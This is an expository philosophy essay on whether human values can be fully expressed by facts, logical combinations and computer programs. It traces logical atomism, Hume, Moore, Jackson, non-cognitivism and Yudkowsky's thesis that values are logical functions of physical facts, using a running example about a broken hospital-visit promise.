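# Can human values be fully captured by facts, logic and computer programs?

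## What the claim says and what "captured" can mean

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether facts, logic and computer programs can express everything that people care about. One side holds that the world ultimately consists of simple facts, and that every human value is either a logical combination of those facts or the output of a program that takes them as input. On this view, someone with all the facts and the right program would have captured everything that matters to anyone.

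The other side holds that no description can fully contain human concerns. On this view, some of what matters to people would be missing no matter how much data a computer had or how it processed that data.

In this dispute, a *concern* is anything a person cares about, moral or not, even if they couldn't name it. Examples include a wish for forgiveness and a dislike of arriving late. The dispute also relies on a distinction between *evaluative* words, which people use to call something good, cruel, fair or worth having, and *descriptive* words, which they use to state how things are without judging them.

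### Facts and their combinations

Suppose Ruth promised to visit her friend Paul in hospital and did not go. "Ruth promised" and "Ruth did not go" are descriptive statements, while "Ruth let Paul down" is evaluative. The dispute is over how evaluative statements relate to descriptive ones.

An *atomic fact* is a fact that has no other facts as parts. On the classical view, it could hold or fail whatever other atomic facts do. Ruth's promise isn't strictly atomic, since a promise involves people, words and times, but it will do for illustration. Ruth may or may not have promised, and either way she may or may not have gone, so there are four possibilities. A *logical combination* is a statement that joins simpler ones with words like "and", "or" and "not", so that its truth depends only on whether they are true. "Ruth promised and did not go" is true in exactly one of the four possibilities.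 "If Ruth promised, she went", as logicians read it, is true in the other three. Someone who knows whether Ruth promised and whether she went can tell whether either combination is true without knowing anything else about the world.

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein calculated the number of possible combinations in his *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921). With n atomic facts there are 2ⁿ possibilities. Each combination is defined by the possibilities in which it is true, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ combinations. Two facts give four possibilities and sixteen combinations, and Wittgenstein printed all sixteen, from the one that is true in every possibility to the one that is true in none. Three facts give 256 combinations, and for ten facts the number of combinations has 309 digits.

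This is a large part of the claim's appeal. If ten facts about Ruth and Paul settle whether she wronged him, then one of those combinations is true in exactly the cases where she did, even if nobody knows which one.

### Where the picture comes from

The idea is older than modern logic. In the seventeenth century, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz planned to define all simple terms, forming an "alphabet of human thoughts", and to give complex ideas signs that showed how they were built from simpler ones. In a letter of 1677, quoted in *The Logic of Leibniz* (Couturat, 2012), he wrote that such signs would let people reason in ethics "more or less as in geometry and analysis". He gave his reasons most clearly in *The True Method*, an essay of about the same date. Nobody checks that 1,677 times 365 is 612,105 by counting stones in 365 piles, he pointed out. People work with the symbols, and anyone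 can repeat the work. If morality, politics and law had equally good symbols, he thought, people who disagreed could pick up their pens and calculate. He added that calculation would yield only what reasoning can draw from the information given, and that experience has to supply the information.

Bertrand Russell gave the modern version its name, *logical atomism*, in 1911. For Russell, an atomic fact is one simple thing having a quality, or several simple things standing in a relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Logical Atomism*, he at times held a stronger form of the view, in which anyone who knew every atomic truth, and knew that the list was complete, could in theory deduce all other truths. They would need to know the list was complete because "Ruth kept every promise she made" does not follow from a list of promises she kept, however long, if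 the list may have left one out. By 1918 Russell had concluded that general truths need their own kind of fact. He was also unsure how to treat beliefs and desires. Paul's hope that Ruth will come is not a logical combination of facts about whether she comes, since he may hope for it and she may not come, or she may come without his hoping for it. A logical atomist must therefore either count his hope as a separate fact or analyse it into something simpler. Russell tried several analyses over the years without settling on one, which leaves a considerable gap if the theory is meant to cover what people care about.

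Wittgenstein's version was the strictest. He held that a list of every elementary proposition (his term for a statement that one atomic fact exists), along with which of them are true, would completely describe the world, and that every other proposition is a logical combination of these. He gave no examples of the simple objects that make up atomic facts. Ian Proops recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein's Logical Atomism* (2004) that Wittgenstein, years later, told his friend Norman Malcolm that he had thought of himself as a logician, and that deciding which things were simple was not a logician's job.

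### The colour problem

Wittgenstein later gave up this view, partly because of colours. A point in someone's field of vision cannot be red and blue at the same time, so if "this point is red now" is true, "this point is blue now" must be false. If both statements are about atomic facts, then atomic facts are not independent.

In the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein had expected further analysis to turn this clash into an ordinary logical contradiction, much as physics might explain it by saying that one particle can't be in two places at once. The philosopher Frank Ramsey objected in 1923 that this only moved the problem, because the impossibility of being in two places at once does not look like a truth of logic either. By 1929, in *Some Remarks on Logical Form*, Wittgenstein had lost his earlier confidence because of qualities that come in degrees.

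Try to analyse "this patch has two units of brightness" as "it has one unit, and it has one unit". The second half repeats the first, so the whole amounts to one unit. Try instead to tell the units apart, as unit A and unit B. Now a patch with a single unit of brightness raises the question which of the two it has, and that is absurd. Wittgenstein concluded that statements of degree do not break down into anything simpler, that numbers must therefore appear inside atomic propositions, and that such propositions can exclude one another. The effect shows up when the two colours stand beside Ruth's promise:

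| First fact | Second fact | "Ruth promised", "Ruth went" | "The point is red", "the point is blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | possible | impossible |
| holds | fails | possible | possible |
| fails | holds | possible | possible |
| fails | fails | possible | possible |

The claim about values loses the independence of the basic facts, so 2ⁿ becomes an upper limit on the number of possibilities. But a verdict can still attach to each possibility that remains, so the basic facts can still settle everything else. These facts do not even need to be simple in an absolute sense, since Russell came to think that analysis could get by with things not known to be complex.

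Wittgenstein's second thoughts of 1932 seem more worrying. He had treated "everything is so" as a long chain of "this is so, and that is so, and so on", and he came to think that this "and so on" is a mistake when the chain has no end. Worse, he had assumed that each general statement had one definite analysis which he merely could not give yet. He had no right to assume this, because he had never laid down a full procedure for analysis. Similarly, someone who says that "wrong" must be *some* combination of facts needs to give a reason for thinking that such a combination exists. Logical atomism has few adherents today, but Hay (2025), in *Logic Science and Engineering in Wittgenstein’s Tractatus*, still tries to rebuild its logic from the book's own resources.

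### Why programs joined the picture

A *program* is a finite list of instructions that a machine can carry out step by step, without using judgement. Programs were added to the claim partly because logical combinations are clumsy. For example, to write "Ruth kept most of her promises" with "and" and "or" alone, one has to fix the number of promises in advance and list the ways of keeping more than half. For 21 promises, the obvious way of doing this takes 352,716 clauses, each naming eleven promises. A program can count the promises kept and the promises broken and compare the two numbers, and the same few lines work for any number of promises.

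The other reason is historical. In 1955 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, concluded that the strings of ones and zeros in a computer could stand for features of the real world as well as for numbers, and that programs could serve as rules relating these strings, so that the machine could infer new facts from old. They later proposed that manipulating symbols is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Dreyfus and Dreyfus's *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a 1988 history by a philosopher and an engineer critical of the project, describes this as turning the picture in the *Tractatus* into an empirical claim and a research programme. (When Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher, speaks of "atomic facts", he means the context-free items such a program works on, whether or not they are independent of one another.) Early results were encouraging,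 and by 1956 Newell and Simon had a program that solved simple puzzles and proved theorems of elementary logic.

Their rival Frank Rosenblatt thought it was a mistake to start by specifying how a machine should behave. He argued that it was easier to build a network that learns to respond correctly and study it afterwards. His approach matters to the dispute about values because it means someone can have a program that does something without being able to say what the program does.

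### Four senses of "captured"

If Ruth did wrong, the claim that facts, logic and programs capture the wrongness of what she did can mean at least four things.

"Captured" can mean that the wrongness is *determined by the facts*. Philosophers call this supervenience: no two situations with the same descriptive facts differ in value. Suppose a second Ruth made the same promise to the same sort of friend and stayed at home for the same reason, and her case matches the first in every other descriptive respect. If the first Ruth did wrong, so did the second. Someone can accept this without knowing which facts matter or how they combine.

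It can mean that the wrongness is *computable*, that is, some program, given any case, halts with the right verdict. Given a description of what Ruth did and the circumstances, the program would answer "wrong" or "not wrong". The wrongness can be computable even if nobody has found the program or could follow it.

It can mean that the wrongness is *codifiable*, meaning that a finite statement in descriptive words, which a person could understand, gives the right verdict in every case. "Breaking a promise is wrong" gives the wrong verdict if Ruth stayed away because her child fell ill, or because Paul rang and asked her not to come. "Breaking a promise is wrong unless there is a good reason" gets those cases right, but only by using the evaluative word "good". A code has to replace that word with a description of the reasons that count, including excuses that nobody has thought of yet.

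Or it can mean that somebody has *specified* the wrongness by writing down a definition or program that identifies it. Whether this is true depends on what people have done so far.

Determination is the weakest of the first three. If a program or a statable rule gets every verdict right from descriptive information alone, then two cases with the same description cannot differ in value. The reverse does not follow, because programs are finite texts that can be numbered in a list, while there are too many ways of assigning "wrong" or "not wrong" to infinitely many cases for any such list. Most of those assignments therefore match no program. Even if descriptive facts determine human values, whether a program matches them is a further question.

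Verdicts can be computable without being codifiable, and the reverse. A program might match every correct verdict using billions of numerical settings that no person could read as a rule. This could happen in networks of the kind Rosenblatt proposed because, as Dreyfus and Dreyfus noted, their inner units need not correspond to any feature a person would recognise. Conversely, a rule may fit into one sentence even though no program can apply it correctly in every case. Suppose Ruth promises to visit if and only if a certain computer program would eventually stop by itself, given unlimited time on a machine that never breaks down. The rule for when she owes the visit is short, descriptive and easy to understand. Yet Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops, so no program can give the right verdict on every promise of this form.

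Specifying something doesn't guarantee capturing it in the other senses. Turing's example is a specification that no machine can apply. If engineers stored a trained network that gave all the right verdicts, they would have specified wrongness without being able to explain it to Paul.

### Representing a concern and having one

All four senses are about representing human concerns, which is different from having them. Paul minded that Ruth did not come. A nurse could record this accurately in his notes, but the notes do not mind anything. Similarly, a program could answer "wrong" whenever a friend breaks a promise without excuse. It might have concerns of its own, but correct answers about Paul's do not establish that. Paul can also mind for weeks without finding words for what troubles him, so having a concern does not require being able to describe it. A critic who says that a machine cannot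 capture human concerns may mean that it cannot represent them correctly or that it cannot have them, and evidence for one of these claims is not by itself evidence for the other.

### What each argument attacks

The main arguments concern different senses of "captured". Philosophers who ask whether a complete list of facts would leave out values are asking about determination. Those who think that any impersonal description leaves out conscious experience, a person's own place in the world, or the love of one particular person are mostly asking about determination too. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that values are logical functions of physical facts. On this view, physical facts determine values through a definite function, whether or not anyone has written it down.

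The argument that evaluative words follow no pattern statable in other words is against codifiability, and many who accept it also accept determination. Dreyfus's argument that human concerns are not data is also against codifiability, and against the assumption that having a concern means storing a representation of it. Attempts to write out common sense, law and values as explicit rules test specification. Their failures count against codifiability only to the extent that there is reason to think better authors with more time would also have failed. The question of whether a single number per outcome can represent what people care about concerns one form a specification might take. Computability is at issue when people argue that some program must match human judgement because the brain is a physical system. Neural networks trained on human verdicts are also relevant to computability, but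 even a network that matched those verdicts perfectly would not give Ruth a rule she could read.

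## Whether a complete list of facts would leave values out

In the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein held that a list of all the true elementary propositions would describe the world completely. In *Lecture on Ethics* (Wittgenstein, 1965), a talk he prepared for a Cambridge society in 1929 or 1930, he later imagined an omniscient person writing such a description in a big book. It would include every movement of every body in the world and every state of mind of every human being who ever lived. He claimed that the book would contain no ethical judgement and nothing that logically implied one.

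### The book of all facts

The claim depends on a distinction between two uses of words like "good" and "right". In the relative use, the speaker compares something with a standard or goal that people have already set. The right road to Grantchester is the one that gets you there soonest, and a good runner covers a certain number of miles in a certain number of minutes. These are statements of fact, so the book contains them.

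The absolute use doesn't depend on anyone's goals. If a man plays tennis badly and says he doesn't want to play any better, people will accept that. If he has told an outrageous lie and says he doesn't want to behave any better, they will answer that he *ought* to want to. Wittgenstein thought that no statement of fact could be, or imply, an absolute judgement. A description of a murder, including its psychology, would be on the same level in the book as a description of a falling stone.

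The book would include feelings. Ruth's pages would record her promise, her evening at home, Paul's disappointment, any guilt she felt and the opinion of everyone who heard about it. The book would hold a full record of what every person cared about. It would lack only the judgement that Ruth ought to have gone, whatever she wanted.

Wittgenstein thought no fact could supply that judgement. He said an absolutely right road would be one that everybody, on seeing it, would have to take by logical necessity or be ashamed of not taking, and he thought no state of affairs has this power over people. But this is a demanding standard for a value. Someone can believe that Ruth wronged Paul without believing that every possible person would feel guilty in her place. For them, the argument rules out only a kind of value they never believed in.

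He also considered the reply that philosophers simply hadn't found the correct analysis of ethical words yet. He said he would reject any meaningful analysis precisely because it was meaningful. In using these words, he had been trying to go beyond the world and beyond language. This makes his position immune to counterexamples, but it gives someone who expects to find an analysis little reason to stop looking. By his own account, the book omits no facts, because it contains every true proposition.

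### Deducing and defining values

David Hume had made a similar observation about murder in the eighteenth century. Hume, in *Of Virtue and Vice in general*, a part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, asked readers to examine a wilful murder from every side. They would find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, he wrote, but never the vice. He then remarked that writers on morality slide from sentences with "is" to sentences with "ought" and never explain how they got there. Philosophers usually turn the remark into an argument like this:

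1. Descriptive premises state only what is the case.
2. "Ought" expresses a relation that no descriptive premise contains.
3. A valid deduction cannot put a new relation into its conclusion.
4. Therefore no "ought" follows from descriptive premises alone.

Hume was more careful. He asked for a reason to accept a deduction that seemed inconceivable to him, and the hospital case supports his doubt. "Ruth ought to have visited" does not follow from "Ruth promised to visit" and "Ruth did not visit". The conclusion follows if we add "people ought to keep their promises", but that premise already contains an "ought".

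The second premise is open to doubt. The philosopher Robert Brandom points out that some words seem to be applied on descriptive grounds but have evaluative consequences. For example, people call a job candidate honest because she usually does what she says she will do, and then treat her honesty as a reason to hire her. In his seminar notes *Jackson—Week 6*, Brandom (2006) asks whether such words are defective or whether practical reasoning would be impossible without them. "Promise" may be one of these words. If promising partly means taking on an obligation, "Ruth promised" already contained an "ought". A defender of Hume will reply that "Ruth promised" was then never purely descriptive, and that the gap between "is" and "ought" lies between "Ruth said the words 'I promise'" and "Ruth promised".

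If Hume's argument works, nobody can deduce values from facts. But Hume thought the vice of a murder lies in the disapproval felt by the person who contemplates it, and that this feeling is itself a matter of fact. He compared vice to colour and heat, which the science of his day located in the perceiver. So for Hume, a list of facts that included everyone's reactions would leave out nothing about vice. Wittgenstein disagreed, because he thought that a state of mind, considered as a describable fact, is no more good or bad than any other fact.

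G. E. Moore, whose definition of ethics Wittgenstein borrowed, asked about definition instead. Moore (1903), in *Principia Ethica*, tried out the proposal that "good" means "what we desire to desire". On that proposal, to ask whether it is good to desire to desire something is to ask whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it. Moore thought it obvious that people who ask the original question have nothing so complicated in mind. His general argument runs:

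1. Suppose that "good" means the same as some descriptive phrase, N.
2. Then anyone who asks "This is N, but is it good?" has misunderstood the words, like someone who asks whether bachelors are unmarried.
3. But for every N, a person who understands the words perfectly well can ask that question.
4. Therefore "good" does not mean the same as N, whatever N is.
5. Therefore "good" is simple, and nobody can define it.

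Wittgenstein agreed with the conclusion. *Notes on talks with Wittgenstein* (Waismann, 1965) records him saying on 30 December 1929 that any definition of the good is bound to be a misunderstanding, with Moore's name in brackets after the remark.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, one objection to the second premise is that if every correct definition had to look trivial, no definition could teach anyone anything. The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson illustrates the point with arithmetic in a passage quoted in *Analytical Descriptivism Revisited* (2002). People can sensibly doubt the result of a long addition because they may have made a mistake, even though the result could not have been different. A definition of "right" might be long enough to leave the same room for doubt. The third premise has a different weakness, which is that it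 covers every possible phrase, but Moore supported it by inviting readers to try the candidates one at a time.

Even if Moore's argument succeeds, it shows something only about meanings. "Heat" does not mean "average kinetic energy of molecules", and people talked about heat for centuries without having heard of molecules, but the heat in a gas is that energy. Goodness could likewise turn out to be a descriptive property even though no descriptive phrase means "good". Yudkowsky, who takes values to be logical functions of physical facts, also needs an answer to Moore.

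### Whether the facts still settle the values

To show that facts do not determine values, one would need two cases with all the same facts but different values. Neither Wittgenstein nor Moore offered such a pair, and Moore's 1922 explanation of intrinsic value relied on the idea that cases with the same facts must have the same value. Hume came closest, with the example of a sapling that grows from an oak's acorn, overtops the oak and kills it. He argued that the sapling stands in the same relations to the oak as a murderous child does to its parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. But only the child has a mind, so the two cases differ in many descriptive facts.

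Most philosophers accept determination. Gideon Rosen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics*, calls it the least controversial thesis in the field, though he rejects one of its strongest forms. One could still resist it by supposing that basic moral principles vary by chance. In one possible world, Ruth's act might be wrong because she broke her word, while in another with exactly the same descriptive facts, only total happiness counts and her act is fine. Henry Sidgwick answered in 1907 that people can accept arbitrary variation in physical facts but not in right and wrong.

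### Jackson's reply

In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), Jackson tried to show that determination is all a defender of the descriptive view needs. The argument uses *possible worlds*, meaning complete ways that things could be. In the passage that Brandom quotes, it goes as follows, with Ruth's case filled in:

1. Take the statement "Ruth wronged Paul". Every possible world in which it is true has some complete descriptive nature.
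2. For each of these worlds there is a descriptive sentence that gives its nature in full. Call these sentences D1, D2 and so on.
3. Join them all with "or". The resulting sentence, D, contains only descriptive words.
4. If Ruth wronged Paul, one of the descriptions is true, so D is true.
5. If D is true, the world matches some world in which Ruth wronged Paul in every descriptive respect. Facts determine values, so she wronged him here too.
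6. Therefore "Ruth wronged Paul" and D are true in exactly the same possible worlds.

Jackson ran the same reasoning for predicates such as "is wrong", and concluded that ethical properties are descriptive properties.

For example, suppose that only three facts bear on whether Ruth wronged Paul over the visit: whether she promised to go, whether she went, and whether an emergency prevented her.

| Promised (P) | Visited (V) | Prevented by an emergency (E) | Did Ruth wrong Paul? |
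|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | impossible |
| yes | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | no | no | yes |
| no | yes | yes | impossible |
| no | yes | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | no | no | no |

Two of the eight rows drop out because Ruth cannot make a visit that an emergency prevented. She wronged Paul in only one of the other six, where she promised to visit, did not visit, and no emergency prevented her. The formula for "Ruth wronged Paul" is therefore "P and not V and not E". She did not wrong him in the remaining five rows, so Jackson's method describes each of them and joins the descriptions with "or". In this case, they simplify to "not P, or V, or E".

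Three facts aren't enough. If Paul had rung to ask Ruth not to come, the verdict in the fourth row would be wrong. Each added fact doubles the number of rows, so a fourth fact makes sixteen, and thirty facts make 2³⁰, or just over a billion. Someone who filled in one verdict per second without a break would need about 34 years, and a thirty-first fact would double that.

Somebody also has to fill in the table's last column, and the table does not explain *why* the fourth row is the wrong one. Jackson's D has the same limitation, since it collects the worlds in which Ruth wronged Paul and so presupposes an answer about each world. Hume's gap therefore survives. Jackson's argument implies that no world makes D true and "Ruth wronged Paul" false, but Hume was asking how a person who knew D could reason their way to the verdict. Similarly, gold could not exist without atoms of 79 protons, but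 nobody could have deduced that number from the word "gold".

Jackson proposed a way to identify the property each evaluative word refers to. He starts with the whole body of ordinary moral opinion, such as that people ought to keep promises and that wrongdoers deserve blame, and replaces each evaluative word with a blank. Wrongness is then whatever property fills its blank. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objected that this assumes exactly one set of properties fits the blanks. If ordinary opinion is loose enough to guarantee that something fits, several sets may fit.

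### How much the reply proves

Williamson's second objection concerns the step from statements to predicates. Jackson assumed that whole worlds with the same descriptive nature have the same ethical nature. That is enough to find a descriptive equivalent for a complete statement like "Ruth wronged Paul". Finding one for "is wrong" requires the stronger claim that any two *acts* alike in every descriptive respect are alike in value, and Williamson finds such stronger claims more dubious. They don't look very dubious in Ruth's case, provided that the description of each act includes its relations to everything else.

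Length is a more serious problem. There are presumably infinitely many possible worlds, so D is infinitely long, and Jackson allowed that it may need a language with infinite sentences. Brandom adds that if particles can take any position along a continuous line, there are more possible worlds than whole numbers, so the descriptions cannot all be numbered D1, D2 and so on. Jackson also did not assume that any procedure could generate them. D is a description in the sense that all its parts are descriptive. Nobody could write, read or store it, and its existence gives no reason to think that wrongness can be codified or computed.

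For this reason, some philosophers doubt that D could be a moral principle at all. Margaret Little argues that such an over-specific list explains nothing, and Jonathan Dancy expects a principle to be something people can use. Philosophers separately dispute whether evaluative words follow a pattern, and so whether the list always reduces to a finite one, as it did for Ruth.

It is also unclear which words are descriptive. Brandom asks whether someone describes a knife or evaluates it when they call it sharp, expensive or badly designed. Jackson counted only the clear cases as descriptive. But the fewer words he counts, the less plausible it becomes that descriptive facts determine values. If we could describe things only by whether they weigh at least one gram, Ruth's broken promise and a kept one would have the same description. Brandom thinks that removing just the words for what could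 or must happen would leave a language too limited for physics.

Even if D exists and is descriptive, Jackson still has to get from "true in the same worlds" to "the same property". Suikkanen, in *Non-Naturalism*, collects the standard counterexamples. A triangle has equal sides exactly when it has equal angles, but having equal sides and having equal angles look like two properties. The same goes for being the only even prime number and being the positive square root of 4. Jackson and his ally Bart Streumer reply that each of these pairs is a single property under two names. They worry that otherwise there would be absurdly many properties, one for every way of phrasing the same condition. Their opponents answer that some such pairs can be distinct properties without all of them being distinct. Suikkanen regards this exchange of intuitions as a stalemate and concludes that Jackson's side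 must either defend a controversial theory of what properties are or assume what it set out to prove.

So the argument does not refute *non-naturalism*, the view that moral properties are a different kind of thing from natural ones. Suikkanen illustrates the view with a story in which God makes every object in the world with all its natural properties, and then rests. A non-naturalist would say the work is unfinished, because God still has to add the moral properties and the laws that connect them with the natural ones. These laws hold in every possible world, so natural facts determine values on this view as well.

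Non-naturalism seems to leave the moral laws themselves unexplained. Nothing can be scarlet without being red, because being scarlet is a way of being red. A non-naturalist can't say that breaking a promise without excuse is a way of being wrong in the same sense, because they think the wrongness is something extra. Some reply that moral laws are among the most basic features of reality and that explanation has to stop somewhere. Critics find that unsatisfying, and I don't think either side has a decisive argument.

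The dispute over properties makes little difference to someone who wants correct verdicts. If wrongness and D are distinct properties but always apply to the same cases, a being that could consult D would never misjudge Ruth or anyone else, though it might be missing a property.

### If valuing is not stating a fact

Jackson's argument starts from statements that are true in some worlds and false in others. *Non-cognitivists* deny that moral sentences are like this. On their view, a person who says "Ruth wronged Paul" expresses disapproval without reporting a fact about Ruth or their own feelings. "I disapprove of what Ruth did" is a report, and it is true or false depending on whether the speaker disapproves. In *A Problem for Expressivism*, Jackson and Pettit (1998) explain that the view depends on this difference between expressing an attitude and reporting it, and they argue that its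 defenders have no persuasive account of how a sentence could do the first without the second. Moore conceded in 1942 that Charles Stevenson's version of non-cognitivism had as good a claim to truth as his own view, but he later took this back, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him.

Brandom traces another standard objection to Peter Geach. Someone can say "If Ruth wronged Paul, she owes him an apology" without disapproving of Ruth. The words "Ruth wronged Paul" seem to mean the same there as they do on their own, so their meaning can't simply be the disapproval a speaker expresses with them.

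If non-cognitivists are right, Wittgenstein's book leaves out no evaluative facts because there are none. Simon Blackburn, a leading non-cognitivist, finds the conclusion of Jackson's argument so implausible that he takes it to refute its assumption that moral sentences state facts.

Non-cognitivists can keep a form of determination. They say it is a mistake to condemn one Ruth and excuse another while believing the two cases to be alike in every descriptive respect. R. M. Hare explained this by the need to teach moral standards, which people can learn only if the standards follow a recognisable pattern. Blackburn pointed to the role of moral attitudes in guiding decisions, and Allan Gibbard to consistency in planning. Critics reply that these explanations show at most that consistency is useful, mainly across situations people might actually face, whereas determination covers every possible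 situation.

Gibbard's version uses something like an endless truth table. He imagines someone who has decided which act to do in every possible circumstance. As Suikkanen notes, such a plan picks out a descriptive property that belongs to exactly the acts the planner thinks they ought to do. Suppose Paul had such a plan, and Ruth's sister had another that excused anyone who hates hospitals. The book of all facts would record both plans accurately, and a program might reproduce parts of them. For a non-cognitivist, though, no further fact in the book makes either plan correct. On this view, a reader who sides with Paul has come to disapprove of what Ruth did, rather than discovered a fact that her sister missed.

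## Whether values are logical functions of physical facts

Wittgenstein thought that a complete book of facts would contain no ethical judgements. Non-cognitivists agree, but say there are no ethical facts for it to omit. In two December 2012 posts on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted that nobody will find rightness among the physical facts. But he argued that moral statements are still true or false, because they report the output of a logical function applied to those facts. A function is a rule that gives exactly one output for each input.

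Both posts begin with a challenge from Terry Pratchett's novel *Hogfather*. The character Death tells Susan to grind the universe to powder, sieve it, and show him one atom of justice or one molecule of mercy.

### Five apples and a six

*Mixed Reference* (Yudkowsky, 2012) describes a table with two piles of apples, one of two apples and one of three. The product of the two numbers is six, but there are only five apples on the table, and grinding them to powder would not reveal a particle of sixness. The statement that the product is six isn't pure mathematics either, because if someone ate an apple from the larger pile, the product would drop to four, while two times three would still be six.

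Yudkowsky explains how the statement manages to be true in roughly four steps:

1. The apples cause what a person sees, and this causal link fixes which part of the world the statement is about.
2. The person sorts arrangements of particles into those that amount to apples on a table and those that don't. Apples don't have to be a basic ingredient of physics for this to work. A computer model of the air flowing round a Boeing 747 may not represent a single quark, and the aircraft still has wings.
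3. The person counts each pile, taking care to count no apple twice.
4. The person multiplies the two numbers. The axioms of arithmetic, which are the assumptions that the rest of arithmetic follows from, settle the answer.

The first two steps refer to something physical and the last two to something logical. Yudkowsky calls this combination a *mixed reference*. "The product is six" makes a real claim about the table, because it is true if the piles hold two and three apples, or one and six, and false otherwise.

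Jackson's method would express the same claim as an endless list of possible worlds. Counting and multiplying replace that list with a short procedure. If wrongness is like the six, there may be a procedure for wrongness too, but Jackson's argument does not guarantee one.

### The Great Reductionist Thesis

Yudkowsky generalised from the apples to what he called the *Great Reductionist Thesis*. It holds that people will eventually be able to express everything meaningful through physical references, logical references or a mixture of the two. He added that both kinds of reference need an "effective" or formal description, in computable or logical form. Roughly, a description is effective if someone could apply it mechanically, without relying on their intuitions.

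Yudkowsky's test case is a sentence about something that never happened: "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have." Most people think this is false. But Oswald did shoot Kennedy, so no arrangement of particles in this universe shows what would have happened otherwise. Yudkowsky evaluates the sentence using a causal model of the actual world, in which no second gunman is waiting. He cuts the shooting off from its causes, sets it to "did not happen", and recalculates everything that depends on it, with the result that nobody else shoots Kennedy. The causal model is the physical part of the reference, and the recalculation is the logical part. The sentence therefore doesn't have to describe other universes, which would add a third kind of thing to physics and logic. This matters for values because excuses often depend on what would have happened. Whether Ruth wronged Paul, for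 example, may depend on whether she would have come if the trains had been running.

Nobody could define this operation until researchers invented causal models, and Yudkowsky concludes that past failures to reduce something don't show that it is irreducible. This inference is reasonable, but it also means that almost no failure could count against the thesis. When a reader asked what would count as evidence, he replied that reduction had been right the last 300 times or so. Another reader objected that he was treating every failure as unfinished work.

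Commenters on *Mixed Reference* also asked why there should be exactly two kinds of thing. Yudkowsky allowed that there might be only one, if someone reduces logic to physics or physics to mathematics. He argued against a third because physics and logic are both "crisp" and no proposed third is. One commenter replied that Yudkowsky had argued for two kinds without showing that there are no others, and suggested experience as the third. Another thought that "no more than two" was an empirical hypothesis, to be tested by seeing how far reduction gets. This seems the best defence of the thesis, though it leaves it unproven for now. Yudkowsky himself had no reduction for the "degree of realness" that seems to make people more likely to find themselves in some quantum worlds than in others, and he called it "magical reality fluid" to show that it was still unexplained.

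In the same discussion he put the odds that his project would work at about 50%. He would count it a success if everything came down to a single kind of thing, and a failure if it still needed the reality fluid. He was more confident about individual cases, giving a 95% chance that the thesis would be right the next time a puzzle about degrees of realness came up, and over 99% for matters that confused him less. None of these figures is about morality in particular, since the project could fail because of quantum physics even if fairness turned out to be perfectly logical.

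Another question was whether the thesis can be expressed in its own terms. If nobody can express "everything meaningful reduces to physics and logic" in terms of physics and logic, then it is meaningless by its own standard. Yudkowsky replied that a finished theory would use logic to describe a class of universes and the ways of representing them. The thesis would then be a claim about physical reality, that our universe belongs to this class. But nobody has the finished theory yet. Rob Bensinger, another contributor to the site, read the thesis as covering only truths. On that reading, its opponents' claims are false rather than meaningless, but the thesis must still be expressible in its own terms if it is true.

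The claim about values can avoid this problem. "Every moral statement reduces to physics and logic" is not a moral statement, so it doesn't apply to itself. But someone who defends only this narrower claim can't argue that morality must reduce because everything does.

### Splitting a pie

In the second post, *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), three people spot a pie at the same moment on land nobody owns. Zaire wants all of it. Yancy thinks a third each is fair. Xannon thinks being fair means giving everyone's idea of fairness equal weight. Yudkowsky agrees with Yancy. He says that in a case this simple, fairness is just the procedure of dividing the pie equally, which gives each of the three people a third.

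Zaire could complain that Yudkowsky has defined "fair" the way he likes. Yudkowsky answers that mathematicians do the same when they assume that two different numbers can't have the same successor. They need assumptions like this to be talking about numbers at all, and they aren't ordering anyone about by making them. Xannon's definition of "fair" as "what everyone thinks is fair" has a different problem, because it leaves unspecified what everyone is thinking about.

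On this account, moral disagreements can have three sources:

| Source of the disagreement | The pie | Ruth and Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Someone misapplies the function | Yancy divides by three incorrectly | Paul thinks emergencies excuse people, but blames Ruth despite hers |
| Someone has the facts wrong | Yancy thinks there are two pies | Paul thinks Ruth promised when she didn't |
| People use one word for different functions | Zaire means something else by "fair" | Ruth's sister excuses anyone who hates hospitals |

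Yudkowsky says that people in the third row want different things, rather than disagreeing about a shared subject. This is hard to accept in Ruth's case, because Paul says that Ruth did wrong and her sister says that she didn't, and they certainly seem to contradict each other. The view also raises the question of whose function "right" refers to. One reader of the post worried that human moral intuitions might diverge too widely, even after careful reflection, for humanity to have a single set of values.

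The pie example reaches its answer by assuming that there are no other *relevant* conditions, but deciding which conditions are relevant is a value judgment. Somebody has already decided that it would matter who had baked the pie and that it wouldn't matter who was tallest. Dividing by three is easy to program, but a complete function for fairness would also have to determine when equal division is the right procedure, which the example doesn't do.

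### Why rightness would be logical

Plato's *Euthyphro* asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Atheists often put a version of this to believers, asking whether killing babies would be good if God commanded it. Anyone who says no has accepted that goodness doesn't come from God's commands. Yudkowsky applies the same test to the whole physical world. With its assumptions filled in, his argument runs:

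1. No physical change could make it good in itself to kill babies. If there were a great stone tablet of morality and somebody recarved it, killing them would still be wrong.
2. If basic moral truths were physical facts, some physical change would alter them.
3. Therefore basic moral truths are not physical facts.
4. Every meaningful statement is physical, logical or a mixture of the two.
5. Therefore basic moral truths are logical.

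Under the first premise, events can still affect what people ought to do. If Paul rings and asks Ruth to stay at home, she no longer has to visit. His call changes the input to the function but not the function itself, just as eating an apple doesn't change multiplication.

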